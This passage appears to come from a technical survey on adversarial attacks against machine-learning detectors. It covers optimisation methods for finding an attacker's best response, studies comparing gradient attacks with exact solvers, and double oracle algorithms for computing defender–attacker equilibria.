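As with random restarts, this small spread doesn't show that the true maximum is close, but it limits how wide a missed peak can be. If the samples were uniform and independent, a single run would have a 95 per cent chance of hitting any given cube about 5 per cent as wide as the three-dimensional feature space. All 300 million samples would have the same chance of hitting a cube 0.2 per cent as wide as the space.

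### A coarse grid with a local search

Many attackers use a grid only to choose starting points, and leave the fine work to a local method.

1. Evaluate u on a coarse grid.
2. Keep the best few grid points.
3. Run a local search, such as L-BFGS-B, from each of them.
4. Return the best result.

SciPy's grid search runs a local search from only the best grid point. It minimises, so an attacker would give it −u. The function in SciPy's example has two deep craters in a plane. On a grid with a spacing of 0.25, the lowest value is −2.892, and a local search from there reaches the global minimum of −3.409. With a spacing of 1, the lowest grid value is −2, in the wrong crater, and a local search from there ends at about −3.30. Running local searches from the two best points on this grid would find the global minimum, because the second-best point is in the crater that contains it.

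Extra starting points don't help if the target fits between the grid points and nothing around it leads the search there. Šilhavý found such a case with one feature between 0 and 10 and a reward equal to that feature. A decision tree flagged everything above 1.43356 except a gap between 1.55121648 and 1.55122995. The gap was about 0.000013 wide, while the 100 grid points were about 0.1 apart. The best attack was inside the gap, and the best one outside it was worth about 8 per cent less. Gradients didn't help because the utility was zero throughout the flagged regions on both sides. Random sampling would need about 3.4 million samples for a 99 per cent chance of finding the gap.

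The gap arose because the largest benign value, 1.5512166, lay inside it and training had penalised the tree for flagging benign events. Šilhavý solved the problem by adding all the benign points to the grid. An attacker who knows what ordinary traffic looks like can do the same with very little effort.

### Basin-hopping

Random restarts discard everything that the previous climb found. Basin-hopping instead begins each climb near the last peak.

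1. From the current peak, change every feature by a random amount of at most s, the step size.
2. Run a local search from the new point until it reaches a peak.
3. If this peak is at least as high as the current one, move there. If it is lower by Δ, move there with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is a setting called the temperature.
4. Repeat, and return the highest peak found.

SciPy's basin-hopping routine makes 100 jumps by default, which takes 101 local searches. Against a mixture of classifiers, each evaluation in those searches has to run every classifier.

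Basin-hopping comes from chemistry. Wales and Doye (1997), in *Global Optimization by Basin-Hopping and the Lowest Energy Structures of Lennard-Jones Clusters*, used it to look for the arrangement of atoms with the lowest energy. They explain it as changing the landscape so that each point takes the value of the optimum that a local search reaches from it. In the worked example, every transfer below 4 GB gets the value 2 and every one above 4 GB gets 6. This removes the dip between the peaks and leaves the maximum unchanged.

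The step size still has to be large enough to reach the next peak. With SciPy's default of 0.5, a jump from the 2 GB peak never lands beyond 2.5 GB, so the search always climbs back to the same peak. SciPy widens the step when the search accepts more than half of its jumps, but only by about 11 per cent after every 50 jumps. It would take 700 jumps for the step to exceed the 2 GB needed to land above 4 GB. With a step size of 3, one jump in six lands there.

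With ten channels, a step size of 3 and a temperature of zero, basin-hopping finds the global maximum after about 50 jumps on average, while random restarts need 1,024. Basin-hopping is faster because it rejects any jump that lowers the total, so it keeps most of the channels that are already right. In some problems, the search must accept a lower peak on the way to a higher one, and a temperature above zero allows this. SciPy recommends a temperature close to the typical difference in height between peaks. At a temperature of 4, the search accepts a drop of 4 about 37 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent at a temperature of 1.

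Basin-hopping works well when good peaks have better ones nearby, which is not the case for some clusters of atoms. For a cluster of 75 atoms, Wales and Doye found the best known arrangement in only 4 of 100 runs, each of 5,000 jumps. The other 96 runs all ended at the best arrangement of a different type, which is much easier to reach.

They also matched the lowest known energy for every cluster of up to 110 atoms, but for 98 atoms that energy was not the lowest possible. Leary and Doye (1999), in *New Tetrahedral Global Minimum for the 98-atom Lennard-Jones Cluster*, found a better arrangement with a variant of basin-hopping. Only 6 of 1,000 random starts reached it, and runs were fifteen times more likely to end at the old one. SciPy's documentation suggests checking a result by running the search from several random starting points. At this success rate, a check with 20 starts would miss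 the better arrangement almost nine times in ten. However, the two energies differ by only 0.004 per cent, and a gap that small would hardly matter to a data thief.

### Evolutionary search

The old record for 98 atoms came from a genetic algorithm, a common form of evolutionary search. The attacker starts with a population of random inputs and keeps the ones with the highest utility. They combine pairs of these, add small random changes to make new inputs, and repeat the selection. A population of 100 over 200 generations takes 20,000 evaluations. Evolutionary search needs neither gradients nor a continuous utility.

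Combining inputs helps when different parts of an input contribute separately to the utility. In the ten-channel example, suppose one input is at the higher peak in each of channels 1 to 5 and another is at the higher peak in each of channels 6 to 10. Each has a total utility of 40, and an input that takes channels 1 to 5 from the first and channels 6 to 10 from the second has the maximum of 60. If the features interact, as in the network built from a 3SAT formula, combining the good halves of two inputs may not produce an input with high utility.

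The genetic algorithms that succeeded on atomic clusters also ran a local search on every new arrangement. Wales and Doye suspect that this explains at least part of the algorithms' success, since it gives them the same simplified landscape as basin-hopping.

### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation is for attackers who can make only a few evaluations, for example because each one is a real upload that might raise an alarm. The attacker fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the values seen so far. For every point, the model gives a predicted utility μ and a standard deviation σ that measures the prediction's uncertainty. The attacker evaluates the most promising point, updates the model and repeats.

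A common measure of a point's promise is its expected improvement over b, the best value found so far. If the point's predicted utility is μ, with standard deviation σ, the expected improvement is (μ − b)Φ(z) + σφ(z), where z = (μ − b)/σ, and Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution function and density of the standard normal distribution. Suppose b = 4. A point with μ = 4.1 and σ = 0.1 has an expected improvement of 0.11, and a point with μ = 3 and σ = 2 has one of 0.40. The attacker therefore tries the second point, although its predicted utility is lower.

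Bayesian optimisation works best with few features and a smooth utility. The time needed to fit a standard Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of evaluations, and finding the point with the largest expected improvement is itself a non-concave problem, which software usually solves with random restarts. If the attacker has a copy of the classifier and can run it thousands of times a second, simpler methods are usually better. A sharp detection threshold violates the usual smoothness assumption, and the Gaussian process can then make wrong predictions with low estimated uncertainty, so its uncertainty estimates are not certified upper bounds.

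### Lipschitz search

An attacker who knows a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how fast the utility can change, can compute a certified upper bound from function values alone. If the utility at xᵢ is u(xᵢ), then the utility at any other point x is at most u(xᵢ) + L|x − xᵢ|. The Piyavskii–Shubert algorithm, from 1972, takes the lowest of these bounds at each point and next evaluates the utility where the combined bound is highest. In the worked example the steepest slope is 3, so L = 3.

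| Evaluation | Transfer x (GB) | Utility u(x) | Best so far | Upper bound on the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 14 |
| 3 | 4.67 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 6.67 | 5.33 | 5.33 | 8 |
| 5 | 2.67 | 1.33 | 5.33 | 6.67 |

Five evaluations prove that the maximum is between 5.33 and 6.67. For every transfer up to 4.67 GB, the bound is now below the best value found, so the attacker can rule out that range, including the lower peak.

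With more features, finding the highest point of the combined bound becomes hard. *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates* (Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz, 2021) analyses a version that needs less computation and divides the space into boxes. It evaluates the function at the centre of each box, adds L times the greatest distance from the centre to any point in the box to get an upper bound, and splits the box with the highest bound. This is also branch and bound, with a cruder bound that doesn't use the network's structure.

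Another variant, Malherbe and Vayatis's LIPO, draws random points but evaluates only those whose upper bound is at least the best value so far. In the probabilistic sense, it never does worse than plain random sampling, but with many features it hardly does better. Serré, Beja-Battais and colleagues (2024) calculate in *LIPO+* that, for one test function, each evaluation can rule out at most 78 per cent of the space in two dimensions and at most 0.2 per cent in ten.

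The guarantee depends on L, which doesn't exist for a detector with a sharp threshold. For a neural network, an attacker with the weights can compute a valid L by multiplying the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a distance, but the product is often far too large to be useful. Malherbe and Vayatis also give a version of LIPO that estimates L from the samples. It still converges to the maximum as the number of samples grows, but the estimate may be too low at any given time, so its bounds aren't guaranteed to hold.

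Even with a valid L, a proof can take far more evaluations than finding the best response. Bachoc and colleagues show that the number needed to certify a result to within ε is nearly proportional to

∫ dx / (u* − u(x) + ε)ⁿ,

where u* is the maximum and the integral covers the whole feature space. Points with utilities close to the maximum add the most to this integral. The extreme case is a constant utility, where the first evaluation finds the maximum but certifying it takes a full grid, since a small bump could hide between any two points.

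The ideal detector from the first section comes close to this case, because the attacker's utility against it is a wide plateau. As a defender's detector gets closer to this ideal, an attacker can more easily find a nearly optimal attack by sampling, and the defender needs more evaluations to certify that no attack does much better.

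## How far gradient-based attacks fall short of the optimum

To measure how far an attack falls short of the optimum, researchers need to know the optimum, so they have to use networks that an exact solver can handle. Three studies from 2017 to 2023 ran both exact solvers and gradient-based attacks on the same images. Most of their networks were small even for their time, and in all three the attacker looks for a small change to a given image instead of searching the whole feature space. Unless stated otherwise, the size of a change in this section is the largest change to any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

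### One attack on ten digits

Carlini and colleagues took ten handwritten digits and looked for the smallest change that would make a network classify each one as each of the other nine, which gives 90 cases. The network had about 20,000 weights and classified 97 per cent of unaltered digits correctly. In each case they ran a Carlini–Wagner attack, then used Reluplex to look for the true minimum. They repeated the comparison on a second copy of the network after *adversarial training* (training on attacked images).

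| Network | Size of change | Cases finished | Attack's mean | True mean | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Largest pixel change | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained | Largest pixel change | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained | Sum of pixel changes | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The last column averages the gaps in individual cases, so it differs from the gap between the two means.

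On the ordinary network, the cases Reluplex finished were mostly those where the attack found a small change. The attack's mean change over all 90 cases was 0.063, which implies a mean of about 0.078 for the 52 unfinished ones, nearly twice that of the finished ones. The gap between the attack and the optimum might have been different on those harder cases. The adversarially trained network gives some reassurance that it was not, because Reluplex finished 90 per cent of the cases there and the average gap was the same.

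Some results were worse than the average suggests. In many cases the smallest possible change was 30 or 40 per cent smaller than the one the attack found, so the attack's change was 1.4 to 1.7 times as large as necessary. When the attack did badly on an image for one target digit, it often did badly for the others too. For one 9 on the adversarially trained network, the smallest possible change was between 21 and 47 per cent smaller than the attack's, depending on the target. In the most extreme cases, as described earlier, the attack did badly because the gradient at first led away from the best altered image for most targets, and random steps before the descent helped little.

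The attack was much better at comparing the two networks. In the 35 cases that Reluplex finished on both, adversarial training made the smallest change 4.2 times as large, and the estimate from the attack was 4.3 times. The attack overestimated the smallest change by about the same proportion on both networks, so the errors nearly cancelled. In 7 of the 35 cases, however, adversarial training made the digit easier to attack, reducing the smallest change by an average of 12.8 per cent.

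### Errors that PGD missed

Tjeng and colleagues compared PGD with their MILP solver by asking, for each digit in a standard test set, whether any change of at most ε can make the network misread it. The four networks below share an architecture with 4,804 ReLU units, but each went through certified training for its own limit ε. The solver settled every image for all four networks, so the comparison includes the hard cases.

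| Limit ε | Misread without attack | Misread under PGD | Misread under the best attack | Share of vulnerable images PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

The last column counts only vulnerable images, which the network classifies correctly but an attack can make it misclassify. By this measure, PGD did worse than the error rates suggest. At ε = 0.1, the two error rates differ by only 0.27 percentage points, but PGD missed about one in nine of the vulnerable images. At ε = 0.4, it missed more than two in five.

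PGD almost always succeeded when a very small change was enough, and its success rate fell sharply as the smallest successful change approached the limit. Tjeng and colleagues attribute this to starting points, since a run succeeds only if the search leads from its starting point to a misread image. With a limit of 0.4, misread images may fill much of the allowed region if the smallest successful change is 0.05. If the smallest successful change is 0.39, they can exist only in a thin layer at the region's edge, and fewer starting points are likely to lead there.

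Distance from the limit is only part of the explanation. Among images that needed the same small change, PGD did better on networks trained for smaller limits. The number of starting points also matters. Tjeng and colleagues used a single random start when they measured how success depends on distance, and PGD would probably succeed on some of the missed images with more restarts.

### A pool of seven attacks

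Marro and Lombardi made the largest of the three comparisons, using 2,241 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and 2,269 small colour photographs from CIFAR-10. For each dataset they trained three architectures in three ways: ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training that also simplified the network. The 18 networks had between about 2,000 and 80,000 parameters. On each image they ran seven attacks, one of which only added random noise, and kept the smallest successful change. They then used Tjeng and colleagues' solver to find the true minimum.

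The table shows how much larger the average change was than the true minimum, for five of the attacks and for the whole pool.

| Attack | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method (one step) | 44% | 32% |
| DeepFool | 22% | 6% |
| Brendel–Bethge | 19% | 509% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 18% | 11% |
| PGD | 11% | 19% |
| All seven attacks | 4.1% | 2.2% |

No attack was best on both datasets, and the pool did much better than any of its members. An attack that does poorly alone can still improve a pool if it fails on different images from the others. The Brendel–Bethge attack, which follows the decision boundary towards the original image, was only fourth best on digits, but removing it raised the pool's gap from 4.1 to 6.8 per cent, more than removing any other attack did.

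Extra computation mattered less than the choice of attacks. With faster settings, the pool's gap was 4.7 per cent on digits and 2.0 per cent on photographs. These runs took about eight hours on one desktop computer, while the main experiment, including the exact solver, took about 45,000 core-hours on a cluster.

The pool's errors were also predictable. A straight-line formula that predicts the true minimum from the pool's result had an average R² of 0.992 for digits and 0.997 for photographs, where 1 would be a perfect fit. A defender could therefore correct for the typical overestimate. However, R² depends on absolute errors, so it can be high even when percentage errors are large on images whose minimum is small. The pool came within 1/255 of the true minimum, one step of brightness in an ordinary image file, for 98 per cent of photographs. But adversarial training on the photographs allowed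 changes of only 2/255, so an error of 1/255 is half the allowed change.

The gap ranged from 0.3 to 8.8 per cent across networks. For all six architectures, it was larger after adversarial training than after ordinary training. Attacks may therefore be least accurate on the networks whose robustness a defender most wants to measure.

Marro and Lombardi left out images for which the solver had not proved its answer optimal. These made up 12 per cent of the digits and 16 per cent of the photographs on average, but 44 per cent for one network. If the pool's average gap on the missing digits were 30 per cent, for example, its overall gap on digits would rise from 4.1 to about 7.2 per cent. They also selected the networks, spending about four months looking for reasonably accurate architectures that the solver could handle.

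The UG100 dataset contains all the altered images, from both the attacks and the solver. Researchers can use it to compare a new attack with the true optimum without running an exact solver themselves.

### Why the results differ

The three studies seem to disagree about how good attacks are, but they measured different things.

| Study | Search | Measure | Shortfall | Cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
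| Carlini and colleagues | One attack | Average size of change | About 12% | 9 or 52 of 90 |
| Tjeng and colleagues | PGD | Vulnerable images missed | 11–43% | None |
| Marro and Lombardi | Best of seven attacks | Average size of change | 2–4% | 12–16% |

Much of the difference between the average gaps in the two studies arises because Marro and Lombardi used a pool of attacks. When they ran the Carlini–Wagner attack alone on digits, its gap was 18 per cent, somewhat more than Carlini and colleagues found. The settings differed, though, because Carlini and colleagues required a particular wrong label and Marro and Lombardi accepted any.

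Tjeng and colleagues' results look worse mainly because, under a fixed limit, an attack fails completely even if the change it finds is only slightly too large. Suppose an attack always finds a change 11 per cent larger than necessary, which was PGD's average gap on Marro and Lombardi's digits. With a limit of 0.4, it would miss every image whose smallest successful change is between 0.36 and 0.4. If the smallest changes for vulnerable images were spread evenly between 0 and 0.4, the attack would miss a tenth of those images.

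That is about the share that PGD missed at ε = 0.1, but far below the 43 per cent it missed at ε = 0.4. An 11 per cent gap would explain the larger figure only if 43 per cent of the vulnerable images had their smallest successful change in the top tenth of the range from 0 to 0.4. Training a network to resist changes up to 0.4 could produce such a cluster, because it removes the easy attacks first. Alternatively, PGD's gap on this network may have been much larger than 11 per cent.

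All three studies depend on the solver being correct. If an attack found a smaller change than the solver's minimum, that minimum would be wrong, but no attack did so in Marro and Lombardi's data. Tjeng and colleagues' solver also found an adversarial example for every image on which PGD succeeded.

### Attacks hidden on purpose

Tjeng and colleagues noticed that someone could exploit PGD's weakness near the limit by training a network to have its adversarial examples just inside that limit. The network would look robust under attack but wouldn't be. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built networks like this for *SoundnessBench* to test whether exact solvers give wrong answers.

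One study trained 26 small networks, each with between 10 and 75 input features, on random points with random labels. For each network, it chose ten points and planted a counterexample near each by changing every feature by at least 98 per cent of the allowed amount. It then trained the network to give the wrong label at the planted points and to resist PGD everywhere else nearby.

All 260 planted counterexamples worked. Zhou and colleagues then searched for these or any other successful changes, using AutoAttack and PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each. In 206 of the 260 cases, the attacks found none.

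The planted points are hard to find because they are very close to the decision boundary. On one network with 25 features, the attacker could change each feature by up to 0.5, but the average distance from a planted point to the boundary was only 0.00026. A cube extending that far in each direction fills about 10⁻⁸² of the allowed region, so random sampling would not find it. Exact solvers also failed to find a counterexample within 100 seconds in most searches, and bugs caused three solvers to wrongly declare some cases safe.

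These results show that a thousand failed restarts can't rule out a hidden attack, even with only ten features. But Zhou and colleagues designed the networks to defeat attacks, so the results don't show how often hidden attacks arise in ordinary training.

### Decision trees

Gaps can be much larger for ensembles of decision trees, where attacks have no gradient to follow. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) compares several attacks with Kantchelian and colleagues' exact method. The paper's own attack relies on every input ending up at one leaf of each tree. It starts from an input that already has the wrong label and repeatedly switches one tree to a different leaf, choosing the switch that brings the input closest to the original while keeping the wrong label. It runs from 20 random starts and keeps the best result.

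The table gives the average size of the smallest change found on ordinary boosted trees. Cube is an earlier attack that changes a few features at random, and HSJA is a general-purpose attack that uses only the classifier's labels.

| Dataset | True minimum | Leaf-switching attack | Cube | HSJA | Exact solver's time per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.056 | 0.059 | 0.080 | 0.078 | 0.08 s |
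| Forest cover types | 0.028 | 0.032 | 0.036 | 0.074 | 10 min |
| Digits, 2 against 6 | 0.065 | 0.097 | 0.143 | 0.277 | 29 s |
| All ten digits | 0.014 | 0.029 | 0.056 | 0.117 | 6 min |
| Images of clothing | 0.013 | 0.028 | 0.038 | 0.065 | 15 min |

On all ten digits, the best attack's changes were twice as large as necessary, and HSJA's were more than eight times as large. The gaps were largest on the three image datasets. On the other six, the leaf-switching attack's average change was at most 25 per cent larger than the minimum. These ratios are approximate, because Zhang and colleagues calculated them from rounded distances and, for the slowest models, averaged the exact minimum over only 50 inputs.

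The leaf-switching attack took less than half a second per input on every dataset. On the largest dataset, the exact solver took 52 minutes, about 87,000 times as long as the attack.

Robust training affected the gap differently here than in Marro and Lombardi's neural networks. On all ten digits, it raised the true minimum from 0.014 to 0.270 and reduced the leaf-switching attack's gap from 107 to 7 per cent. A defender therefore can't assume that attacks become less accurate as a classifier becomes more robust.

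### From distance to utility

All of these studies measure how far the attacker has to move, or whether a move within some limit succeeds. A data thief cares about utility instead, and a small gap in distance can mean a large gap in utility.

One reason is that two changes of the same size can give the attacker very different utilities. In the worked example with peaks at 2 and 6 GB, suppose the thief starts with a transfer of 4 GB and looks for the nearest one with a suspicion score of zero. Transfers of 2 GB and 6 GB both qualify, and both are 2 GB away. An attack that returns 2 GB has found the smallest possible change, but it earns a utility of 2 when 6 was available.

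A hard limit can have the same effect. Suppose a fraudster can change each feature of a payment by at most 0.1, and the smallest change that avoids detection is 0.098. If the best change an attack finds is 0.102, its distance gap is 4 per cent, about the average for Marro and Lombardi's pool on digits. That change exceeds the limit, so the payment fails and the fraudster loses the entire reward.

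In strategic classification, an applicant whose utility is the reward minus the distance moved loses 0.02 by moving 0.52 instead of 0.50. The search error can also change the applicant's label. Suppose the reward is 2 and the smallest sufficient change is 1.95, but the applicant finds only one of 2.03. Moving that far would exceed the reward, so the applicant doesn't move and gets the negative label instead of the positive one. This lowers their utility by only 0.05, but it can matter a lot to someone predicting the classifier's decisions.

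A search can also match the optimal utility with a point far from the one an exact solver would choose. This could happen against the ideal detector from the first section, where every point with a high enough reward gives the same utility.

The studies also tested only small changes. More ReLU units can switch on or off over the whole feature space than near a given image, so a thief who can choose any transfer searches a region with more bends that could create local maxima. The gaps of 2 to 12 per cent therefore can't be assumed to apply to an unrestricted search.

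### Networks too large for an exact answer

For most large networks nobody knows the true optimum, but an exact solver can sometimes narrow the range. Tjeng and colleagues did this for their largest network, a colour-photograph classifier with 107,496 ReLU units. With changes of up to 8/255, PGD caused an error rate of 76.5 per cent, and the solver proved that the true rate was between 77.3 and 77.6 per cent. The network misclassified 72.9 per cent of photographs without any attack, so PGD missed roughly a fifth of the correctly classified photographs that were vulnerable. The network had undergone certified training, which makes the solver's task much easier.

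For ordinary networks, fast methods can still prove that no change below a certain size works, but that size may be far below the true minimum. When Tjeng and colleagues tested several such methods on small digit classifiers, the best lower bound was less than half the true minimum. This left a wide range between the bound and an attack's result in which the true minimum could lie. Solvers have improved a great deal since then, as the competition results show, but large image classifiers remain difficult.

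Benchmarks for large networks therefore compare attacks with one another. The benchmark of 102 attack implementations described earlier is the main example. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, ran it on five CIFAR-10 classifiers and four classifiers of larger photographs, with at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. Their optimality score compares areas under curves of accuracy against the size of the change, which works out to

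score = (D − a)/(D − b).

Here a is the attack's average change, b is the average of the best changes any attack found, and D is the largest of those best changes. The averages cover images the classifier labels correctly before any attack, and any change larger than D counts as D.

On CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 97.5 per cent and the one-step fast gradient sign method scored 63 per cent. No attack scored 100 per cent, so even the best missed some changes that other attacks found.

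An attack can score highly even when its changes are noticeably larger than the best known, because the formula divides by D − b instead of b. For example, if the largest best-known change is five times the average, a score of 97.5 per cent means the attack's average change is 10 per cent larger than the best-known average. That would be close to PGD's gap from the true minimum on Marro and Lombardi's digits.

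The score also doesn't measure error that all the attacks share. On small networks, the best of seven attacks was still 2 to 4 per cent above the true minimum on average. Cinà and colleagues pooled many more attacks, which should reduce the gap, but their networks were much larger and may have more local optima, which could widen it. We can't tell which effect is stronger without knowing the true minimum for those networks.

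## What an inexact best response does to a computed equilibrium

When an attacker's search against a fixed classifier misses the best response, the attacker loses some utility and the classifier looks safer than it is. An inexact search does more damage when the defender uses it to design the defence. Many methods for computing an equilibrium call a best-response oracle in every round, and the oracle's outputs determine which classifiers the defender ends up with and when the computation stops.

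### The double oracle algorithm

McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced the double oracle algorithm in 2003 for zero-sum games with too many strategies to list. *Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games* (Adam, Horčík and colleagues, 2020) extended it to continuous strategies, such as points in a feature space. For an attacker and a defender, the algorithm works as follows.

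1. Start with a short list of attacks and a short list of classifiers.
2. Solve the small game in which each player can use only their own list. This takes a linear program, which gives a mixed strategy p for the attacker and q for the defender.
3. Ask the attacker's oracle for a best response to q, and the defender's oracle for a best response to p, among all possible strategies.
4. Let v⁺ be the attacker's utility when the attacker switches to their new response, and v⁻ the attacker's utility when the defender switches instead. Stop if v⁺ − v⁻ is at most ε.
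5. Otherwise, add both responses to the lists and return to step 2.

The defender can limit the attacker's payoff to at most v⁺ by playing q, and the attacker can guarantee at least v⁻ by playing p, so the value of the full game lies between v⁻ and v⁺.

In one of Adam and colleagues' test games, the players pick numbers x and y between −1 and 1. The player who picks x, here the attacker, receives 5xy − 2x² − 2xy² − y, and the other player loses the same amount. The value of the game is −0.48. Starting from x = 0 and y = 0, the algorithm proceeds like this.

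| Round | Value of the small game | v⁻ | v⁺ | Gap | New strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | y = 1 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | 0.125 | 1.125 | x = 0.75 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −1.833 | −0.219 | 1.615 | x = 0.375, y = −1 |
| 4 | −0.55 | −0.55 | −0.480 | 0.070 | x = 0.1875 |
| 5 | −0.484 | −0.484 | −0.467 | 0.018 | x = 0.28125 |

The gap grows for three rounds before it collapses. Adam and colleagues note that this can happen even in finite games, so a growing gap doesn't mean that an oracle has failed.

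### What the convergence theorem assumes

In a finite game, the lists can't grow forever, so the algorithm ends at an exact equilibrium. For continuous games, Adam and colleagues prove that it stops at an ε-equilibrium after finitely many rounds whenever ε is positive. With ε = 0, it may run forever and its strategies may not converge. But they always have a convergent subsequence, and the limit of every such subsequence is an equilibrium. *Multiple Oracle Algorithm to Solve Continuous Games* (Kroupa and Votroubek, 2021) extends the theorem to any number of players and to games that aren't zero-sum.

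The proof needs three assumptions.

- **Compact strategy sets.** Each player's strategies form a closed and bounded set, so any endless sequence of responses has a subsequence that converges. A feature space with bounds qualifies. A classifier's weights qualify only if they have bounds too.
- **A continuous utility.** An inequality that holds in every round then also holds in the limit.
- **Globally optimal responses.** The proof compares each new response with every possible strategy, including ones that never enter the lists. A response that is only locally optimal doesn't support this comparison.

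A classifier with a hard threshold violates the continuity assumption, because the attacker's utility jumps at the threshold. For the same reason, Kroupa and Votroubek exclude the classic Colonel Blotto game, in which two commanders divide their troops among battlefields and the larger force wins each one outright. Adam and colleagues could include a version by replacing the jump between defeat and victory with a slope.

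Without continuity, the gap between v⁺ and v⁻ may never shrink. Suppose that every undetected attack is worth 1, and that the defender can flag any finite set of exact transfer sizes. Ordinary traffic almost never matches these sizes exactly, so flagging them does not raise the false-alarm rate. The defender's best response to any list of attacks is to flag them all, so v⁻ is 0. The attacker's best response is a size that no classifier on the defender's list flags, so v⁺ is 1. The gap is therefore 1 in every round. A very flexible decision tree behaves almost this way, because it can flag a tiny interval around each known attack. Roussillon and Loiseau prevent this by limiting how fast the detection probability can change, so that flagging one size also makes nearby sizes more likely to be detected.

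A defender may also have only a finite set of classifiers to choose from. *Can Reinforcement Learning Solve Asymmetric Combinatorial-Continuous Zero-Sum Games?* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2025) proves that an equilibrium exists when one player has finitely many strategies and the other chooses from a compact set, provided the utility is continuous in the second player's choice. Neural networks with continuous outputs meet this condition, but decision trees don't.

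### How the oracles' errors add up

Let U(p, q) be the attacker's expected utility. Suppose the attacker's oracle always comes within δₐ of the best response, and the defender's oracle within δ_d. The attacker's true maximum against q is then at most v⁺ + δₐ, and the lowest utility to which the defender can hold p is at least v⁻ − δ_d. If the algorithm stops when v⁺ − v⁻ ≤ ε, then

max U(·, q) − min U(p, ·) ≤ ε + δₐ + δ_d.

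U(p, q) lies between this maximum and minimum, so neither player can gain more than ε + δₐ + δ_d by changing alone.

*Online Double Oracle* (Dinh, Yang and colleagues, 2021) proves a result for finite games that looks stronger. If both oracles come within ε of the best response, the algorithm converges to an ε-equilibrium, not a 2ε-equilibrium. The results are consistent because v⁺ − v⁻ adds both players' gains, whereas an ε-equilibrium limits each gain separately. Kroupa and Votroubek's algorithm checks the players separately and stops when neither has a measured gain above ε. With inexact oracles, the attacker could then gain at most ε + δₐ and the defender at most ε + δ_d.

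The two errors have different consequences for a defender who deploys q. The exploitability of q is at most v⁺ + δₐ, whatever δ_d is. A poor oracle for the defender may miss a better defence, but it doesn't hide how bad the current one is. A poor oracle for the attacker may find an attack worth less than the best one, but never more, so its errors always make the defender look safer than they are.

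When the errors come from random sampling, more samples can make them as small as necessary. *Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025) plans patrols against poachers with a double oracle algorithm that estimates utilities from samples. The paper proves that the algorithm reaches a 4ε-equilibrium with high probability if the defender's utility is concave and the number of samples grows fast enough. This guarantee requires at least 300 times as many samples per distribution by the tenth round as in the first, but the paper's experiments used 500 samples throughout.

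A gradient-based attack has no such guarantee, because running more steps doesn't limit how much higher another peak might be. We therefore have no value to enter for δₐ, so the formula gives no guarantee.

Local search may still give the right answer. Kroupa and Votroubek's theorem requires global optima, but in some of their experiments they use Ipopt, a local solver, and report that it works well enough. One of these games takes place on a circle, and each player's utility against any fixed opponent is a single sine wave with only one peak, so any local maximum is also the global one. In another, a version of the Blotto game, an earlier theorem confirms that the result is an equilibrium. An attacker's utility against a neural network is not guaranteed to have a single peak, and there is no such theorem to confirm the result.

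### Stopping too early

The earlier worked example shows how a local oracle can stop the algorithm at the wrong defence. Detector A has the suspicion score s(x), which falls to zero around the nightly backup of 6 GB, and the attacker's utility is u(x) = x − 2s(x). The defender can now also choose detector B, whose score rises from 0 at 2 GB to 2 at 4 GB and stays there, so it always flags the backup. These false alarms cost the defender 1. To keep the game zero-sum, the table adds this cost to the attacker's payoff, which doesn't affect the attacker's choice of transfer.

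| Transfer | Against A | Against B | Against A or B with equal probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 GB | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 6 GB | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 8 GB | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |

The algorithm starts with only detector A and a transfer of 2 GB. The attacker's oracle runs gradient ascent from the current attack. Since 2 GB is already at a peak, the oracle returns 2 GB, and v⁺ = 2. The defender's oracle compares the two detectors against 2 GB and keeps A, so v⁻ = 2. The measured gap is zero, so the algorithm stops and reports an exact equilibrium with a value of 2.

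The attacker's true best response to A is 6 GB, which is worth 6. The formula gives the right answer here, because δₐ is 4 and the attacker can gain exactly 4 by switching. But the defender sees only a gap of zero and cannot know this. The error also leads to the wrong defence. Drawing A or B with equal probability would limit the attacker's payoff to 4.5, but the algorithm never tries B because no attack on its list makes B worthwhile.

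### Cheap search first, exact search last

The oracle doesn't need to be exact in every round, because the small game can include any attack, and a response that improves on the current strategy is useful even if a better one exists. Only the decision to stop requires a guarantee. If a solver certifies an upper bound on the attacker's utility against q and a lower bound on what p earns, the difference between these bounds limits how much either player can gain by deviating, regardless of how the algorithm found p and q.

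The defender can therefore use a gradient-based attack in most rounds and call an exact solver only when neither the attack nor the defender's oracle finds an improvement. In the example, this takes two exact searches.

| Round | Defence | Attack | Value | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2 GB | 2 | Local search finds nothing; exact search finds 6 GB, worth 6 |
| 2 | A | 6 GB | 6 | The defender's oracle finds B, which lowers the payoff to 3 |
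| 3 | B | 6 GB | 3 | Local search climbs to 8 GB, worth 5 |
| 4 | A or B, equally likely | 6 GB (¼) or 8 GB (¾) | 4.5 | Local search finds nothing; exact search proves that no attack is worth more than 4.5 |

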